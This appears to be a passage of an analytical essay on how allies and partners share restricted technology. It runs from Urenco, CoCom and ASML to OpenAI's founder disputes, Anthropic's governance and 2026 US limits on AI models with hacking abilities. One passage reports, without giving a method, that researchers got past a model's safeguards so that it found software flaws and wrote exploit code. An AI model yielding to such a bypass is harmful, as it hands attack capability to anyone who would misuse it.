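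This separation was unusually tidy. The CIA could run the company alone and had the money to buy its partner out. Germany could not expose the Americans without admitting its own part in more than 20 years of spying, so the CIA did not have to rely on Germany's promise to keep quiet. Journalists suspected the company from the 1990s, but the full story came out only in 2020.

### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

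Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Centrifuges can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The three countries pooled their technology, and each hosts an enrichment plant. By the end of 2012 Urenco supplied nearly 30 percent of the world market, and its owners were the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

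A member with its own plant has power in Meng and colleagues' sense, not just a benefit that the others can withdraw. But each member must also trust the others to guard designs that belong to all three.

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work at FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he had visited the advanced enrichment plant at Almelo, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). *Part 1* (2021), an account of the affair's early years, points out that under the treaty all three governments should have had to approve a non-national's access. The United States had pressed the Netherlands and others to classify centrifuge technology in the 1960s, partly because it feared a foreigner might obtain the designs.

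Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and led the country's enrichment programme. Argos (2004), a Dutch radio programme, obtained a secret Dutch government report from July 1979, which concluded that he had been able to collect all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. He may have seen drawings for the 4M, the most modern centrifuge at the time of the report. For many years, people had assumed that he stole outdated designs.

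The partners had a joint committee to oversee security, but relied on each government to watch its own contractors and report problems. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breaches. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that a Dutch working party had examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities, and that Britain had its report in confidence (Hansard, 1980).

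Britain and West Germany did not exclude the Dutch. A speaker in the Commons said the joint committee had agreed to monitor security more closely, with regular reports from the authorities in all three countries (Hansard, 1979). The Americans had frozen atomic talks with Britain after Klaus Fuchs's arrest, but they could make bombs without British help. By the late 1970s Urenco had a working plant at Almelo and customers to supply, so expelling the Dutch would have damaged all three countries, and it would not have recovered the designs.

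Urenco therefore stayed together but failed to keep its technology from outsiders. Centrifuge technology reached Pakistan and Iran, and Dutch officials later confirmed its apparent spread to Libya and North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence, but a higher court overturned the verdict.

### Peter Williams

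Khan wanted to build a bomb for Pakistan, while Peter Williams, who sold restricted hacking tools half a century later, seems to have wanted money.

Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency until the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. He then became general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds weaknesses in software and writes code to exploit them. In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of its hacking tools over three years. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

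He reportedly made $1.3 million, and he admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. He had also agreed to give the broker paid "follow-on support", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. In 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, plus cryptocurrency and property including a house, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

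The governments that were supposed to share these tools had not fallen out, and better relations between them would not have stopped Williams. His career in an allied intelligence agency presumably made him seem trustworthy. The threat of prison deters someone like him only if he expects to be caught.

### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

Members of an export-control group have to give up sales, so cheating can look like ordinary business. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. By 1987 it had 16 members, including the United States, Japan and most of NATO.

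CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty behind it (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). Its members drew up secret lists of goods to restrict, and a member needed the consent of all the others to export a sensitive item on the lists. But each government decided whether to bring a sale to the committee at all, and CoCom had no sanctions for those that did not. It had a permanent staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000.

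The restrictions also cost some members more than others. Trade with the East made up 1.7 percent of American exports, but between 2 and 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries. The United States wanted longer lists, but the Europeans and Japanese often doubted that the extra items had much military value.

A 1976 case shows how CoCom's controls could reward less scrupulous members. The Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind when it learned that similar presses were available from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that French firms had exported such machines without asking CoCom. But France never admitted this, so CoCom turned down the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

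The United States mostly overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressure would destroy the group. That was probably sensible for a while, since retaliation did not seem to help cartels survive, but firms could also learn not to take the rules very seriously.

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. American spies working for Moscow had revealed that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their noise. The Soviets approached Toshiba Machine through a small Japanese trading company, and Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers to control them.

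CoCom banned the export of machine tools that could move a cutter along three or more axes at once, and these had nine. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant, and Kongsberg made similar claims to the Norwegian authorities. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

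Inspectors could have caught the lie by looking at the machines, but Japan had only 34 people checking exports against the CoCom rules, and Norway had six officials overseeing licences. The Tokyo District Court noted in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) that the Japanese officials generally assumed application forms were truthful and trusted a large company. Some may have done worse, since Japanese newspapers reported a memo in which a ministry official explained how to get round the rules.

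Kazuo Kumagai, the trading company's Moscow representative, told CoCom about the sales, allegedly after trying to blackmail the firms involved. American officials said they had pieced the story together from other clues, and both accounts may be true. Toshiba Machine's staff then destroyed documents and submitted a false report to the ministry.

The criminal penalties were light. The time limit for prosecuting the original sales had expired, so the Tokyo court could convict only over spare parts and software Toshiba Machine supplied in 1984. It fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences.

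Governments imposed heavier penalties of other kinds:

- Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million.
- Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.
- In December 1988 the United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company for three years. It also stopped buying from them and their parent companies, with some exceptions, according to an executive order held by the National Archives.

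The two sales brought in about $28 million. If Toshiba Machine had expected to lose $100 million when caught, a 28 percent chance of discovery would have been enough to cancel the expected gain, even if all the revenue had been profit. But the company had little reason to expect such a large loss, because the United States had treated earlier cases leniently.

Norwegian police found that over ten years French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Only West Germany, of the countries involved, had cooperated with police requests for help. Officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents about the sales.

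The military damage is much harder to establish. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and that American officials contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. The Tokyo judges found no proof that the deal had harmed international peace and security. Toshiba had an interest in playing down the harm, while the Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls.

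CoCom survived the scandal. Japan and Norway strengthened their laws and hired more licensing staff, which suggests that American anger could improve compliance once the evasion was too embarrassing to ignore. The group ended because its main target disappeared. Its members dissolved it in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and later replaced it with a looser arrangement.

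### Chip-making equipment

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan are now having a similar argument over selling chip-making machines to China. A few companies in these countries make most of the advanced equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The United States restricted exports of advanced chip-making tools in October 2022 and pressed its partners to do the same. In 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands limited exports of some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

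In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced equipment in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would apply American rules to their companies' machines, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

Much of the cost would fall on ASML, a Dutch company. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and that the bill could put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk. Two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The bill's American sponsors, whose complaint is much the same as Cyril Bath's in 1976, are concerned about unfairness to American toolmakers, which also sell a great deal to China. They argue that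 if the rules bind American firms more tightly than their foreign rivals, China can buy from the rivals and the American firms lose money for nothing.

The argument is about what the terms of the export controls should be and who sets them. Hardly anyone is accusing the Dutch government of cheating, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage. A Dutch ministry spokesperson called rules that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". Wrubel recorded the same grievance in the 1980s, when some CoCom members considered American controls on re-exported goods an infringement of their sovereignty.

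ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. A Chinese supplier of advanced lithography machines would make the arrangement far less useful, much as new entrants undermine cartels. But China has been trying to build such machines anyway, and continued sales and servicing help its chipmakers in the meantime.

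The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June 2026, when ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). At the end of November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, but it was relaying a Politico report.

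This did not stop the bill. On 8 December the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defence package, both of which included it, and a vote was possible within days. The new text would require a licence to service equipment in Chinese chip factories, exempt factories in China that belong to foreign companies, and expire after five years. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington the next day to lobby against it, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026).

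A complete break between the Dutch and the Americans is unlikely because neither can easily do without the other. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to enforce its rules abroad, but the most advanced chip factories, including those in the United States, need ASML. If the bill passes, the Dutch could adopt the American restrictions or let Washington impose them. Either way, they would keep the technology but lose much of their say over who can buy it.

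## Founders and boards of AI companies

Company founders, unlike allied governments, can sign contracts that a court will enforce, but they still have to agree on the terms. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, which later created ChatGPT, could not agree on them.

### The 2017 dispute over OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, the investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks, and they had a common rival in Google. In a May 2015 email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

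By 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they could expect from donations. They agreed to set up a for-profit company, so they now had to decide who would hold its shares and board seats, who would be chief executive, and therefore who would control the technology.

Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk show that he proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. With 16 members, he would have a quarter of the votes. According to OpenAI, he also wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive.

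Musk's voting rule made it hard to trust that his control would be temporary. A new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, or six votes on a board of seven, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer who might have ended their majority. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's later testimony that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. If he did refuse, this was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described.

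On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman to say that they had been about to commit themselves but had realised it was a mistake. They thought Musk might keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended in 2017. They told Musk that they objected to any arrangement under which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI.

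They had doubts about Altman too, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they expected their shares to make them enough money.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. Each side therefore feared what the other would do once it no longer needed help. Altman wrote back that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but he privately admitted that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

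### Musk's departure and lawsuit

In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". By OpenAI's account, he wanted to merge it into Tesla, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. He resigned as co-chair in February. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and in 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft.

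Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused the others of betraying its charitable purpose. According to 97.9 WEVE, he testified that he had known about the early discussions of a for-profit company but that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He asked for $150 billion in damages, to be paid to the nonprofit, and for the removal of Altman and Brockman.

OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, had one registered in September 2017, and left when he could not control it. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* adds that he had borrowed its researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving software and then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. Altman testified that when the founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

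The documents partly support both sides. Musk's emails show him seeking control of a for-profit company, so his co-founders had good grounds for worrying about his terms. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* quotes Brockman's private notes, which came out in the lawsuit: "this is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". Musk therefore seems to have been right that at least one co-founder wanted to be rid of him.

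On 18 May 2026, after 11 days of testimony and arguments, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The court therefore did not decide who had broken their word. In principle, courts can make founders keep their word, but Musk sued six years after he left, when OpenAI was already one of the world's leading AI companies.

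### The group that founded Anthropic

In late 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. OpenAI announced his departure amicably, saying the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei has since said that the group wanted to combine building larger models with more work on safety, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He has denied that OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was the reason he left.

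These accounts are compatible, but both sides had reasons to be polite, and Anthropic benefits commercially from its reputation for safety. No published emails from this split are as revealing as those from 2017. We can therefore be much more confident about what divided Musk from his co-founders than about what divided Amodei's group from Altman.

The departure of Amodei's group from OpenAI resembles Britain's decision to build its own atomic bomb, but it was much easier to carry out. The group already knew how to train large models, and investors were willing to pay for the computers. OpenAI could not stop them, and it gained a competitor with many of the same skills.

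### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive and did not answer to shareholders. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members voted Altman out: Sutskever and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two members were Altman and Brockman.

Sutskever testified that he had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). CTech reports that, at the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document about Altman's behaviour. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Toner testified that the board had no single reason for removing him but was concerned about his honesty and his resistance to its oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

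Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had pitted executives against each other and undermined her. But she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the board to justify its decision more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

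The board lost control within days. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees about an "evil coup". Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, a count also given in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever signed it too, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned after five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

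The board could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and in the computers that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft also had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued the work itself if the staff had joined it. The directors therefore had to choose between a working company with Altman and a nearly empty one without him. They looked for an alternative, and Sutskever confirmed at the trial that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a merger.

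Most employees also had money at stake. They had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. We can't tell how many signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many to protect their shares, and how many because everybody else was signing.

Like the captains in Myerson's court, OpenAI's employees could act together, and each could see from the letter how many others would leave. But the board had told them very little about what Altman was supposed to have done, and they used their collective power against the directors rather than against their leader.

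These events supported Musk's 2017 remark that the employees' greatest power was their ability to leave. His co-founders Sutskever and Brockman had doubted this, but both later used that power. This does not refute their argument, because they expected the threat of leaving to lose its force only once the company was clearly on track to AGI.

The aftermath was much like that of a failed coup against a dictator. Altman had learned who opposed him, and by the end of 2024 Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI. But nobody was imprisoned, and each soon founded an AI company. In May 2026, Sutskever valued his remaining OpenAI stake at about $7 billion.

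### How often founders leave

Founders often leave these companies. By August 2024, eight of OpenAI's 11 founders had left. At least six of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026. Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, had lost at least three founders by January 2026, two to OpenAI and one to Meta. One of Sutskever's two co-founders at Safe Superintelligence left for Meta in 2025.

But founders of ordinary start-ups often leave too. Noam Wasserman of Harvard Business School studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. He reported in 2008 that half of their founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and that fewer than a quarter still held the job when their companies went public. These figures are an imperfect base rate for AI companies because they count founders who gave up the top job, often because investors wanted someone else, whereas the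 AI counts include founders who left for any reason.

Still, attributing every departure to the power of AI would be a mistake. Eight departures from a group of 11 over almost nine years does not look extraordinary for a start-up. It seems more unusual that many of those who left joined or founded a direct competitor, which was easy because their skills were scarce and investors were eager to fund them.

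Anthropic is the main exception. All seven of its acknowledged co-founders were still there in October 2026, more than five years after they started the company. Some had known each other for over a decade, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. They had also left OpenAI together, so the group was less likely to include people who disagreed with them about OpenAI's direction.

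### Why they fell out

Fear of one person's control has the strongest evidence behind it. Sutskever and Brockman described this fear in an email that they presumably did not expect to become public, and they lost their biggest donor as a result. Like Lord Cherwell in 1941, they objected to being at a partner's mercy even if his intentions were good. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). But Sutskever and Brockman had come close to accepting Musk's terms. Six years later Altman, whom they had praised as a counterbalance to Musk, was himself accused of escaping oversight.

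Safety probably mattered most in the departure of Anthropic's founders, although the evidence for this is largely their own account. Its role in Altman's removal is less clear. McCauley connected the board's doubts about its oversight to the rising stakes for AI safety, but Toner's stated reasons concerned Altman's conduct rather than a particular dangerous decision.

Money sometimes held people together. Sutskever and Brockman kept quiet about control for weeks because they hoped for a good return, and in 2023 employees had a financial reason to keep OpenAI intact. But the need for billions also started the 2017 dispute, because raising that money meant creating a for-profit company whose ownership and control the founders had to divide.

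Personality is the hardest explanation to test. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, and witnesses who disagreed about what to do with Altman gave similar descriptions of how he treated colleagues. Founders in other industries fall out over such things too. The AI founders' belief that they were building AGI seems to have made ordinary rivalry harder to settle, because a founder who thinks the company may decide the future has little reason to accept a junior role in exchange for money.

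### One share for seven founders

Anthropic's founders have tried to tie themselves together with a legal structure, which the company set out on 26 October 2026 in its filing to sell shares to the public. Musk would have had a majority of OpenAI's shares, but Anthropic's seven founders own roughly equal amounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single "Class F" share, which will belong to a company owned by the seven, the Founder LLC. It will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The main rules, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and the Reuters report explain them, are:

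- A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share.
- If no majority can agree, the share follows the split among votes from ordinary, "Class A", shares.
- A founder loses their say by quitting, dying, selling too much stock or being removed for "cause".
- The share lapses once fewer than three members have remained for 90 days.

The founders have a good reason to compromise. If they cannot reach a majority among themselves, the Class F share follows the ordinary shareholders' vote, so a founder who blocks a majority leaves the decision to those shareholders.

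The limits on removal are just as important. Four of the seven can control the share, and if they could also expel members without cause, they could remove the other three and divide the influence among themselves. In Egorov and Sonin's model of members with equal votes, a group of seven is unstable for this reason, while a group of four is stable. The founders' safety therefore depends on what counts as "cause" and on courts enforcing the rule. The minimum of three also discourages the last few members from turning on each other, since a pair would soon lose the share altogether.

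Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that each founder can name a confidential, ranked list of successors, so the group need not shrink when a founder dies or retires. The founders can also give away most of their wealth without losing their votes, and all seven have pledged 80 percent of their Anthropic stock to charity. This arrangement separates influence from money, which OpenAI's founders had struggled to do.

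Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding, and the company has often called him a co-founder, but he is not in the group and will have no say over the share. Anthropic says his role has not changed. Dario Amodei was already speaking of seven co-founders in 2024, so there is little sign that the others recently pushed Mann out.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the founders, elects four of the company's seven directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. On paper this resembles OpenAI's nonprofit board, because most of the directors do not depend on the founders for their seats. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Employees will have their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters. If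 Mowshowitz is right, the rules give some formal power to founders and employees, the groups that turned out to hold power at OpenAI in 2023. That would make a similar standoff less likely, but it would also make the trust a weaker check on the founders.

A founder can still leave. The Class F share has no economic value, so a founder who quit would lose a vote but no money. They could then take their knowledge to a competitor or start one, as all seven did when they left OpenAI.

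## Governments and companies sharing restricted AI models in 2026

In 2026, while Anthropic's founders were arranging to keep control of their company, they lost some control over who could use its most powerful models. The US government intervened because these models could find software flaws and write code to exploit them, which helps both defend and attack computer networks.

A restriction does not always mean that a group of holders is splitting. A rule that developers must let officials test their models before release is ordinary regulation. A government or company that cuts off particular partners, such as allies, is excluding them. Some disputes are rivalry over computing capacity, because these models run on a limited number of computers and one customer's use leaves less for the others.

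| Date (2026) | Decision | Who made it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Label Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Pentagon | Exclusion |
| April | Give about 50 organisations access to Mythos | Anthropic | None of these, since it created the group |
| April | Oppose adding about 70 more | White House | Rivalry over capacity, with a security concern |
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from two new models | Commerce Department | Exclusion |
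| 26 June | Restore one of them to American organisations | Commerce Department | Continued exclusion of allies |
| 26 June | Limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers | OpenAI, at the government's request | Mostly regulation |
| July–August | Review models and help choose who gets early access | White House | Regulation that could be used to exclude |
| September | Keep new models from British testers | White House and Anthropic | Exclusion |

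### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April and decided not to put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. They used the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider and did not receive copies. In Meng and colleagues' terms, this access was a benefit that Anthropic could withdraw rather than a share of its power.

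The security case for a short access list was that defenders needed a head start. Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands and also write the code to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

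By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Releasing the model to everyone at once would probably have helped attackers first, because they could have exploited flaws that nobody had yet repaired. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners' head start would be brief.

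Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 partners, which left most defenders without the model. On 23 April OpenAI gave thousands of vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was less capable of finding flaws than Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Even with Anthropic's short list, a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day it was announced. That gave officials some reason to worry about a longer list.

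### Scarce computers and a dispute with the Pentagon

At the end of April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model.

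David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. But an Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

If the officials were right, the users of Mythos were an exclusive group in Olson's sense, because each new member left less computing capacity for the rest. But on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, about twice the number the White House had opposed adding. Anthropic may have obtained more computers by then, officials may have become less worried about misuse, or capacity may never have been the main problem.

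The Pentagon was trying to do without Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and talks broke down early in 2026. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. In March a federal court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, finding that the Pentagon meant to punish the company, not to protect national security. The two sides were still in court in July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

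Anthropic kept its models, but the Pentagon excluded it from decisions about their military use by rejecting its conditions. The exclusion was hard to sustain because other officials wanted the models. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, kept using Mythos. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The government was plainly not the single player that models of rivalry usually assume.

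### The June order against foreign nationals

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order also gave agencies a role in choosing the "trusted partners" that would get early access. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warning that an administration could use this role against companies it was in conflict with.

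Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export control. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from two versions of a new model released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order did not cover older models, which may be why some early testers still had a version of Mythos.

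The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had released the model to hundreds of millions of people. If any of them could unlock the abilities of Mythos, waiting for a full investigation might have been dangerous.

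However, the public evidence for that danger was thin. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts were also sceptical. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said almost nobody in his industry believed the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

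A ban based on nationality was also badly suited to the problem. An American criminal could have kept using the bypass, while engineers protecting an ally's power grid would have lost a tool for finding flaws. Chatham House argues that restricting a model just before release does not slow development of the next one, and that shutting out allies weakens the cooperation they would need in a shared crisis.

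On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to roughly 20 customers, at the government's request. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

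These two limited releases affected allies differently. OpenAI was waiting for tests before a general release, and the Commerce Department had finished its evaluation by early July, according to Quartz (2026). This process was close to ordinary regulation, although no law required it. The approval for Mythos 5, by contrast, covered only American organisations, so Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait.

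The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to report security risks and to work with the government on how it released future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

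Some foreign partners waited much longer than 18 days. ENISA, the EU agency that had lost its access in June, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until 10 September. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

### Who keeps the list

In July the American broadcaster CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI needed its approval for the partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). A White House official disputed this, saying decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*.

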